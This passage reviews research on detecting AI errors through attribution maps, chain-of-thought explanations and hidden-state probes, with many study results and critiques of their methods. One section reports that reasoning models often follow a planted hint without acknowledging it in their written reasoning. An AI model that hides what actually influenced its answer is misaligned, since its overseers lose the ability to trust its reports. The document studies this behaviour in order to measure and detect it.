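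Attributions are also unaffected by some irrelevant changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes them as detecting shifts "that interact with the model". If a model gives no weight to a patient's postcode, a change in postcodes does not affect the attributions, although it would trigger an alarm in a monitor of the raw inputs.

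But attributions can shift without accuracy falling. In the example with swapped ranges, the correct answer is still the sum of the two numbers plus some noise, so the model is as accurate as before. Accuracy can also fall without a shift in attributions, for example if the correct answer becomes the difference between the numbers while the inputs stay the same.

In the chest X-ray study, an aggregate attribution statistic would have missed a serious failure. When the convolutional network moved from NIH to Stanford, the median enrichment of its positive findings fell by only 0.01, but the share of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) it detected fell from 42% to less than 1%. The network still ranked X-rays for edema fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but the threshold chosen at NIH was far too high for Stanford. A few labelled cases of edema would have revealed the problem.

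## Explanations read by people

A detector that reduces a saliency map to one number discards most of what the map shows. A person who sees the whole map might recognise the highlighted patch as a hospital's tag and know that it has nothing to do with disease.

An explanation could help people find a single wrong answer but not a flaw in the whole model, or the reverse, because the two don't always occur together. A network that recognises birds by the sky behind them is flawed, but its answer is right for every bird photographed against the sky. A network without such a flaw still gives some wrong answers.

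### Flaws planted in a model

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four defects in image classifiers and examined how the attributions changed.

| Defect | How the researchers planted it | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every training bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Maps highlighted the background |
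| Wrong training labels | Swapped 10% of the "bird" and "dog" labels | Maps for mislabelled images looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Damaged weights | Replaced trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer | Maps from several methods hardly changed |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other images | Some maps looked like those from a network trained on clothes |

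The network trained on images with misleading backgrounds had clearly learned to use them. When the researchers showed it sky or bamboo without an animal, it gave the answer associated with that background 97% of the time. The methods that failed to react to damaged weights, such as guided backpropagation, change the usual rules for computing gradients. Their maps barely depend on the network's later layers, so even an expert could not use them to find damage there.

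Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median rating for a sound model was 3 or 4, depending on the attribution method. It was 1 or 2 for the model trained on wrong labels, and 2 or 3 for the one that relied on backgrounds.

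Participants rejected three of the defective models mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. In effect, they supplied the correct labels themselves, which is impossible when nobody knows the right answer. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might behave differently on tasks they know nothing about. The maps mattered more for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that its maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway.

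#### Cues that the user doesn't know about

Users can easily suspect a cue such as a bamboo forest once an explanation map highlights it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cues that users have no reason to expect. They added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To test each network, they added the cue to images it had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed if its answer changed to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

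When an image contained the tag, the flawed networks' maps highlighted it, but so did the maps of sound networks. The table shows how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Identical maps would score 1, and unrelated ones close to 0.

| Images | Attribution method | Flawed network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
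| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On dog images, the unflawed network's gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more than the flawed network's did. Someone who checked whether the maps highlighted the tag would therefore raise false alarms about unflawed networks. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and no attribution method revealed it reliably even when the researchers knew to look for it.

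A user who doesn't know the cue may only have images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions fail in this case too, but their evidence is less clear. On hand X-rays without the tag, gradient maps from flawed and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.37, which they class as weak. The maps differed, but the score doesn't establish whether the cue caused the difference or whether any two separately trained networks would differ as much.

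They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible misleading cues. The explanations were gradient maps averaged over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad), a score for how much the model's answer depends on a chosen concept such as stripes (TCAV), or the training images that most influenced the answer. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives median recommendations on a scale from 1 to 5.

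| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Explanations without a warning made people less willing to recommend the flawed model, but not enough for them to reject it. Only TCAV with a warning brought the median willingness to recommend it down to 2. TCAV requires someone to name the concept in advance, so it can confirm a suspected problem but is unlikely to reveal one that nobody suspected.

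#### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that such similarity scores are hard to interpret. In one of their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, while ideal heatmaps scored 1. Their alternative replaces the human reader with a trained classifier:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on a cue and 100 that don't, each from different starting weights.
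2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. With integrated gradients, the classifier's accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 on one set of simple shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on another. Its accuracy was 0.68 to 0.89 with influential training images and 0.57 to 0.74 with a method that extracts concepts from activations. On the second set of shapes, integrated gradients revealed the flaw at least 98% of the time even when the image had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class, but Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that a person could use.

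These results show only that the maps contain the information, so they are compatible with the failures of human readers. The classifier also had an advantage over any person inspecting a single model, because it learned from 140 networks whose flaws were known. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each cue, and anyone able to build such a training set would already know which cue to check for.

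### Clinicians and a biased model

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes a 2023 experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model, and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps over the chest X-rays. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age such as low bone density.

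Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat, but even 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the loss. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what the heatmap means. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone will recognise the problem only if they realise that the model is using the bone to estimate age.

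Other studies of doctors measured overall accuracy, which doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the doctors caught. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the second gain was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, adding explanations to the AI's answers didn't improve accuracy either. Some maps may contain few signs of an error, since in the chest X-ray study even false positives usually had maps concentrated on the chest.

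### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Language models can explain their answers in words, and reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. Such an explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer. An explanation can be correct but unfaithful, as when a model copies an answer from a hint and then writes a valid proof of it.

To measure faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a particular answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures as the starting point for a larger test.

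Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. It also depended on the type of hint, and was 79.4% for hints from an illicitly obtained answer key but only 35.5% for claims that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

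These rates depend on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The overall rate rose to 82.6% when Young used a different classifier that began with a keyword search. Young did not test the leading commercial models, whose rates may differ.

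The remaining 30% of cases are worrying for error detection because the hint made the answer wrong and the reasoning gave no sign of it. Readers who see only the final response miss more. In a keyword-based comparison, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of hint-influenced cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the response did not.

### Steps that a reader can check

Written reasoning can expose errors even when it is unfaithful, because the validity of a step doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. If a model writes that 17 boxes of 24 pens contain 418 pens, a reader can work out that the number is 408. If the premises are true and every step follows, the answer is right even if the model took it from a hint. Confirming an answer this way requires a reader who can check every step, and it helps little when the model recalls a date from memory, because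 there are no steps to check. A faulty step doesn't prove the answer wrong, since the conclusion may not depend on it.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether people can find a bad step by inserting single errors into correct GPT-5 reasoning and showing the results to 50 participants in six formats. With an ordinary chain of thought, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct chains. Participants most liked a format that states a plan before carrying it out, but with it they located only 57.1% of the errors and had a false-alarm rate of 19.2%.

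Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so every percentage rests on fewer than 50 judgments. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without, and could have found errors by comparing the versions. The formats didn't all cover the same kinds of question.

A model's own mistakes seem harder to find. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave 80 people four solutions to school mathematics problems, two right and two wrong, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. People who read ordinary reasoning judged 68% of the solutions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Others read reasoning divided into self-contained steps that they could check one at a time. They rated it more useful and easier to use but judged 62% of the solutions correctly, and this drop in accuracy could be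 due to chance. The self-contained version was about three times as long, which may have cancelled any benefit. The model solves about 95% of such problems, so its errors probably came from unusually tricky ones.

### Reviewing answers with and without reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included a group that saw answers without any reasoning, which neither of the previous two experiments had. They recruited high school graduates, 25 in each of five groups, to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for accuracy.

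| What participants saw with the answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Full reasoning | 46.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% |

Full reasoning did not help people catch wrong answers, but it made them less likely to reject right ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this better for the one-sided argument than for the full reasoning, which did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. People had the highest detection rate when they saw arguments for and against, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the seven-point lead over no explanation could easily be chance.

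When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and 56% of their judgments were correct, compared with 36% accepted and 67% correct when they found it unhelpful. Confusing reasoning may therefore be a rough warning that an answer is wrong. Tidying it up could remove that warning, although readers in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found summaries easier to follow than DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning. Language models judging answers can be more easily persuaded than people, and in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) they accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning.

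Experts might make better use of an explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, some with advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

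The overall gain from step-by-step reasoning is weak evidence that the reasoning exposed errors, because the diagnostic advice that came with it was also correct more often (80% against 75%). Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as without it (25.0% to 30.6%). A regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the reasoning, but the reasoning had no significant benefit on cases where the advice was equally correct in every format.

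A third group of radiologists saw five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they still chose it 63% to 80% of the time, far more often than the other groups followed wrong advice. Showing alternatives is apparently not enough to make readers more critical. In contrast, the arguments that Palod and colleagues tested gave readers specific reasons to doubt the answer.

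## Probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct

People who check a model's answers see only its words or a picture of its attributions. A probe learns from graded examples which activation patterns accompany wrong answers, whether or not anyone can interpret them. Many probes have high AUROCs, but it is less clear what they detect and how much of it could be detected from the model's outputs alone.

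### Building a probe

Most probes for error detection follow a similar recipe:

1. Ask a model a few thousand questions and keep its answers.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. For each answer, record the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer and token.
4. Rescale every activation to the same mean and spread, then fit a logistic regression that predicts the marks from *h*.
5. Measure the AUROC on questions that played no part in the fitting.

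The logistic regression estimates the probability of an error as

P(*E* = 1 | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

where *w* holds one weight per activation and *b* is a constant. Suppose a layer has two activations, with weights of 1.2 and −0.8, and *b* is −0.5. The hidden state (1, 0.5) gives a sum of 0.3 and an error probability of 0.57. The hidden state (2, −1) gives 2.7 and 0.94.

Real hidden states are much longer, which makes overfitting easy. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted probes to 3,584 activations per answer, using only 1,750 multiple-choice answers. With more weights than examples, a probe can usually fit even random marks perfectly. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, had 15,090 graded responses, but one of their probes still overfitted, with an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801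 on new data. Compressing the 5,120 activations to 512 combinations before fitting raised the AUROC on new data to 0.894. A stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well.

The split in step 5 has to keep all answers to the same question together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can recognise a question from training and repeat the label it saw there. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that this kind of leak inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model.

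#### Choosing the layer and token

The best layer to probe varies. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that a probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B rose steadily from 0.741 at 20% of the network's depth to 0.898 at 85%. Rathmayr and colleagues got their best results near the middle of four smaller models, and their AUROC was 0.05 to 0.08 lower at the final layer. Researchers normally choose the layer by testing several on part of the training data.

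Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, an influential early probe, in 2023. It is a small neural network with three hidden layers, trained on a language model's activations at the last token of true and false statements, when the model has processed the whole text. Orgad and colleagues showed in 2025 that the signal is concentrated in the tokens of the answer. For example, if a model writes "The bridge opened in 1932, after eight years of work", a probe should use the activations at the date rather than at the full stop.

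A probe can also use activations averaged over the whole response. In a comparison by Rathmayr and colleagues, this gave an AUROC of 0.803 for their largest model, compared with 0.703 for the second-last token of the response. The last token of the prompt gave 0.522, barely above chance, because the model had not yet processed the response the probe was evaluating.

### Reading before and after the answer

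A probe can also use the hidden state at the prompt's last token to predict whether the model will answer correctly, which would save the compute needed to generate a bad answer. But if the model chooses its tokens with some randomness, it may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The hidden state before the answer is the same on both runs, so the probe must give both the same score and can learn only how likely the model is to answer correctly.

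*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared probes applied before and after the answer on Qwen 3.5 4B. AUROC rose from 0.63 before the answer to 0.83 after it on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and from 0.81 to 0.92 on BBH, a set of general reasoning problems. A separate classifier given only the question text reached 0.74 on BBH but 0.53 on MedQA, which is close to chance. Much of the pre-answer signal on BBH may therefore come from some questions looking hard.

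These figures come from a model that Alkiek and colleagues fine-tuned so that its hidden states would predict correctness. The fine-tuning raised the later probe's score on MedQA by 0.12, so that probe would have scored about 0.71 on the unmodified model. It raised the earlier probe's score by at most 0.04. The model's answers hardly changed, and its accuracy moved by less than two percentage points.

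The probes control how much computation the model uses. On a single device, the model answers directly, and a probe's score on the finished answer determines whether to accept it or try again with step-by-step reasoning. On MedQA, this policy used reasoning on 29% of questions and reached 85.7% accuracy at 33 seconds per question. Reasoning on every question reached 86.2% at 81 seconds. The probe on the prompt was too weak to help on a single device, and the tuning procedure disabled it. It was useful on a server with four sizes of the model, where the system could use it to skip the smallest model before generating any text.

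The policy can also send doubtful answers to a person. On MedQA it sent 8.7% of answers, which removed 32% of the wrong ones. The model was wrong on 14.3% of questions overall, so about half of the answers sent to a person were wrong. On BBH, when 10% of answers were sent to a person, the policy left wrong answers on 4.9% of all questions, compared with 7.6% when the probability of the answer's tokens decided which to send. The probe left fewer errors than the standard confidence scores in five of six settings, but it had the advantage of fine-tuning on thousands of graded answers.

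### Semantic entropy probes and attention

Probes can also predict correctness indirectly. Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024 to avoid sampling many answers each time a question is asked. During training, one samples about ten answers per question and computes their semantic entropy. The probe learns to predict this number from the hidden states of a single run, so it needs no sampling once trained. Training takes extra computation but doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

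Like semantic entropy, a probe trained to predict it is likely to miss errors that the model repeats consistently, because its training labels mark them as safe. A probe trained on graded answers could learn to flag these errors.

Other detectors use attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Lookback Lens measures how much of each token's attention goes to a supplied document and how much to the model's own earlier words. A summary that draws mostly on the model's own words is suspicious. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) tested these measurements on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A logistic regression on each token's attention had an AUROC of 0.73, while a recurrent network that processed the same measurements in sequence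 had 0.838, because unsupported tokens tend to come in runs.

Attention and hidden states may contain much the same information about errors. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, a detector that uses attention found the start of false passages about as well as the one that uses hidden states, with an average precision of 0.371 against 0.362. Itkin also built a detector that uses neither, and instead combines word overlap with the document, a separate model's judgment of whether the document supports each sentence, and the probability that a small outside model gives each token. It had an AUROC of 0.840 on RAGTruth. The attention detector was tested only on answers from open models, so the results are not exactly comparable, but using attention offered no obvious advantage.

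### What a probe may be detecting

The usual interpretation of a successful probe is that the model has some information about its own mistakes. A high AUROC doesn't establish this.

#### Difficulty

A probe may predict correctness only by detecting which questions are hard. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 60% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether a question is hard would have an AUROC of 0.75. It would be useful for deciding which answers to review, but it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group.

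Kirin tested this explanation on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. Each question gives a few facts and logical rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. An earlier test used all the reasoning before the final answer line, but in 56% of the answers the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been judging a finished answer. Kirin therefore used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded cases where an answer had already appeared. The table shows how well different types of evidence predicted whether the final answer would be correct.

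| Evidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Word frequencies in the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Length of the proof and of the prompt | 0.686 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned text classifier (DeBERTa) | 0.770 |

The probe's performance looks impressive compared with token probabilities, but much less so compared with two simple facts about the question. On a second set of 1,164 questions, all with long proofs, token probabilities combined with six such facts had an AUROC of 0.681, and hidden states alone had 0.683. Combining all of them gave 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over token probabilities and the six facts had a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it could be due to chance.

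Comparing answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. Kirin used 73 pairs from the second set, each with a right and a wrong answer to one question. The probe gave the right answer the better score in 74% of pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and the facts about the question. The hidden states therefore contained information about more than the question's difficulty.

The probe may have detected that the model was about to commit to an answer too soon. In 78% of such pairs, the conclusion came earlier in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of these pairs but in only 52% of the others. Committing too soon is a plausible warning sign, but detecting it is much narrower than knowing the correct answer. The result also didn't clearly carry over to school mathematics, where the probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs,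 or to another version of the model, where it did so in 57%. Both figures are compatible with guessing.

#### The visible text

Hidden states also encode the words that the model has read and written. If a wrong answer contains a vague phrase or an odd date format, the probe can learn to recognise it, but so can a classifier without access to the activations. In Kirin's study, the fine-tuned text classifier matched the probe across questions. On pairs of answers to the same question in the second set, even a word-frequency classifier matched the probe at 75%.

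A probe that only recovers what is in the text can still be useful, because the model has already computed the hidden states and reading them takes almost no extra compute, whereas a text classifier is another model to train and run. But such a probe will miss errors that leave no trace in the text.

#### An answer that the probe works out

A flexible probe might do part of the task itself. Suppose a model adds two whole numbers, and its hidden state encodes whether each number and its answer are odd or even. The sum must be even if both numbers are even or both are odd, and odd otherwise. A neural network probe trained on graded sums could learn this rule and flag every answer that breaks it. The probe would then detect real errors even though the model had never checked its answers.

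A logistic regression can't do this with those three facts, because each fact helps predict correctness only in combination with the others. It could succeed only if some layer had already combined them. Rathmayr and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring linear probes. More flexible probes don't always do better. When Li and colleagues used a network of the same shape as SAPLMA on multiple-choice questions, its AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.829 for logistic regression.

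### Reading another model's hidden states

Several studies from 2026 show that probes can often predict whether a model's answers are correct without using that model's activations. This suggests that, in those cases, the probes aren't detecting private information the model has about its own errors.

Rathmayr and colleagues used RAGTruth's answers, which come from GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. They gave each document, question and answer to a different model, the observer, which processed the text without generating any. A logistic regression on the observer's hidden states then predicted whether the answer contained anything the document didn't support. The AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 across four observers. Leaving one of the six models' answers out of the training data changed the AUROC by no more than about 0.02.

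Part of this performance probably comes from identifying which model wrote each answer. GPT-4 wrote unsupported content in 9.3% of its answers and Mistral 7B in 55.8%, so a probe could predict unsupported content partly by recognising Mistral's style. When Rathmayr and colleagues measured the AUROC separately for each writer and averaged the results, the best observer's score fell from 0.894 to 0.857. Answer length explained little of the performance, with an AUROC of 0.664 on its own.

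They also asked each observer directly whether the answer contained unsupported content, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This gave AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728, far below the probes. They conclude that the hidden states contain information that the observer's stated verdict lacks. That may be right, but the probe was trained on 15,090 graded answers, while the direct question was a single untuned prompt. LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on the same annotations, reached 0.864, only 0.030 below the best probe.

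The two detectors made different mistakes. A weighted average of their scores had an AUROC of 0.924, 0.060 higher than the text classifier alone. The probe helped most on summaries, where an unsupported claim may use the same vocabulary as the document.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* compares the hidden states of Mistral 7B, which wrote the answers, with those of SmolLM2, a much smaller language model that read them. The best classifier on SmolLM2's hidden states located the start of false passages with an average precision of 0.242, against 0.221 for the best classifier on Mistral's. Guessing would have given 0.005. But the test data contained only 57 such starting points, the researchers trained each classifier once, and Mistral's hidden states did better with the two simplest classifiers. The comparison shows little more than that a model's own activations are not always much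 better than another model's.

Observer probes are useful in practice because they can check the answers of a commercial model whose activations outsiders can't read, and they don't need retraining whenever the company changes the model. But they undermine the idea that probes reveal information a model has about its own errors. On RAGTruth, an observer has the source document, so it can find errors by comparing the answer with the source, without detecting any uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer.

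Answers from memory may be different, because an observer that has never learned when a bridge opened can't check the date, while the model that wrote it might have an internal sign of guessing. Testing this would require probes on both models for the same answers, with equal training data and observers of similar ability. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test the writers' own hidden states, and could not have done so for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo.

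### PARALLAX: 22 detectors on six datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu suspected that many published AUROCs reflected how researchers had built the test data. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B, using six datasets, and repeated the main comparisons on eleven other open models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains a correct and a false answer side by side, so they included a score based only on how similar the false answer's wording was to the reference answer's. This score can't be used in deployment because it requires the correct answer, but it shows how well wording alone separates the two classes.

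The table compares it with the average probability of the answer's tokens and with two trained probes, SAPLMA and DRIFT. The version of SAPLMA here is a logistic regression on the last token at one layer, not the original neural network. DRIFT, the researchers' own method, uses the differences between hidden states at four layers.

| Dataset | Wording alone | Token probability | SAPLMA version | DRIFT |
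|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal cases | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| RAGTruth (supplied documents) | – | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| HaluBench (mixed questions) | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The problem is clearest on HaluEval, where DRIFT scores 0.96 but wording alone is enough to reach 0.98. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the test with freely generated answers, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62. Any detector's high score on HaluEval could therefore come from phrasing rather than error detection.

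On HaluBench, where the prompt doesn't contain the answers, the two probes both averaged 0.879 over all twelve models. The label-free EigenScore, which compares the hidden states of sampled answers, scored 0.50 on Llama. But wording alone reached 0.77, so a good part of the probes' success could come from the text here too.

Almost every method failed on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results also include 0.78 for a probe on the variation of activations across samples and 0.39 for another trained probe. Some other figures also conflict, such as DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu, which appears as both 0.55 and 0.89. The large differences in the results are therefore more reliable than any single figure.

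#### Who wrote the answers

The researchers conclude that models give high probability to their wrong tokens, so detection has to use internal representations. This follows only if the models wrote the answers themselves, and apparently they didn't. ChatGPT produced HaluEval's false answers, TruthfulQA comes with answers already written, and the six models that wrote RAGTruth's answers are not among the twelve in the study. Each dataset also has one set of marks for all twelve models, which would make no sense if each model had written its own answers.

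If so, the token probabilities measure how predictable a sentence was to Llama when Llama didn't write it. A model can assign high probability to a fluent misconception even if it would have answered the question correctly. The near-chance results for output scores are therefore weak evidence about how well a model's confidence detects its own errors. By the same reasoning, the probes were observer probes, so their 0.91 on HaluBench shows that hidden states help to judge a text but doesn't establish that a model can detect its own mistakes.

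Rathmayr and colleagues did better on RAGTruth, reaching 0.88 to 0.89 with observer probes. A likely reason is that they had 15,090 graded answers for training, while PARALLAX used about 400 and DRIFT had to find weights for 49,164 numbers. On TruthfulQA, 250 graded answers were enough for nearly the best performance, but that dataset is easier, so the figure is a poor guide to how many answers harder datasets need. Earlier work reported AUROCs of 0.803 for SAPLMA and 0.809 for semantic entropy probes, both using the hidden states of the Llama models that wrote the answers.

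### What hidden states add to the outputs

Li and colleagues asked how much a probe improves a detector that already uses everything visible from outside the model. They had Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answer two kinds of question about computer security, open recall and multiple choice. In the open recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and has to supply its catalogue identifier, such as CWE-79. An answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, but a real identifier for the wrong weakness counts as right, so this task tests the detection of made-up identifiers.

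The output baseline combines five kinds of evidence:

- which identifier or option the model gave
- the form of the answer, such as its length
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples, with stated confidence on the recall task
- the text of the question

A separate logistic regression turns each of the five kinds of evidence into one score, and another logistic regression combines the scores. Li and colleagues measured how much a probe on the hidden states adds by giving the final regression the probe's score as a sixth input and changing nothing else.

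| Model and task | Outputs | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, open recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The 95% intervals for all four gains exclude zero. But the probe's gain was smallest on open recall, where its AUROC was highest, at 0.944. Reporting that AUROC alone would have given a very misleading idea of the probe's value.

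The output baseline did so well on open recall because the same identifiers recur. A classifier given only the identifier Qwen had written reached 0.983, since it could learn during training which ones were fake. Li and colleagues made the task harder by dividing the identifiers into five groups and grading each test answer only on identifiers from one group. The output baseline fell to 0.809, and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.029. This task is somewhat different, and the researchers say they can't tell from their data how the probe would do on identifiers absent from its training data. Still, the result suggests that the gains on the original task were tiny more because the baseline was almost perfect than because the hidden states lacked useful information.

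The multiple-choice gains are more interesting, though they also depend on the baseline. Llama usually explained its choice, but at first the baseline included only the text of the chosen option. Adding the full response cut Llama's gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen usually wrote just a letter, so its gain barely changed. For Qwen, token probabilities and agreement between samples did slightly better alone (0.826) than the whole baseline (0.820), so the gain over the best output score is about 0.023.

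A stronger text baseline might reduce the gains further. The current baseline represents text by the frequencies of words and short strings of letters, and in Kirin's first test a fine-tuned language model did far better than word frequencies. Kirin also found that the method of combining evidence can hide the value of a good baseline. Compressing thousands of activations together with a handful of output scores left the output scores with almost no weight, so the combined detector performed like one that used only the hidden states.

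#### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In PARALLAX, output scores performed close to chance, and trained probes performed much better. In the study by Li and colleagues, output scores accounted for most of the predictive performance, most likely because the models wrote the answers they were judging. When a model wrote the answer, token probabilities show how strongly it preferred that answer over the alternatives, and repeated samples show whether it would give the same answer again. They don't show this when the answer comes from somewhere else.

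An experiment in the same study supports this. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and sample agreement, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell from 0.820 to 0.568. The apparent gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, but the combined detector fell from 0.849 to 0.825. A researcher who compared a probe with a baseline lacking these signals could therefore report a large improvement for a worse detector.

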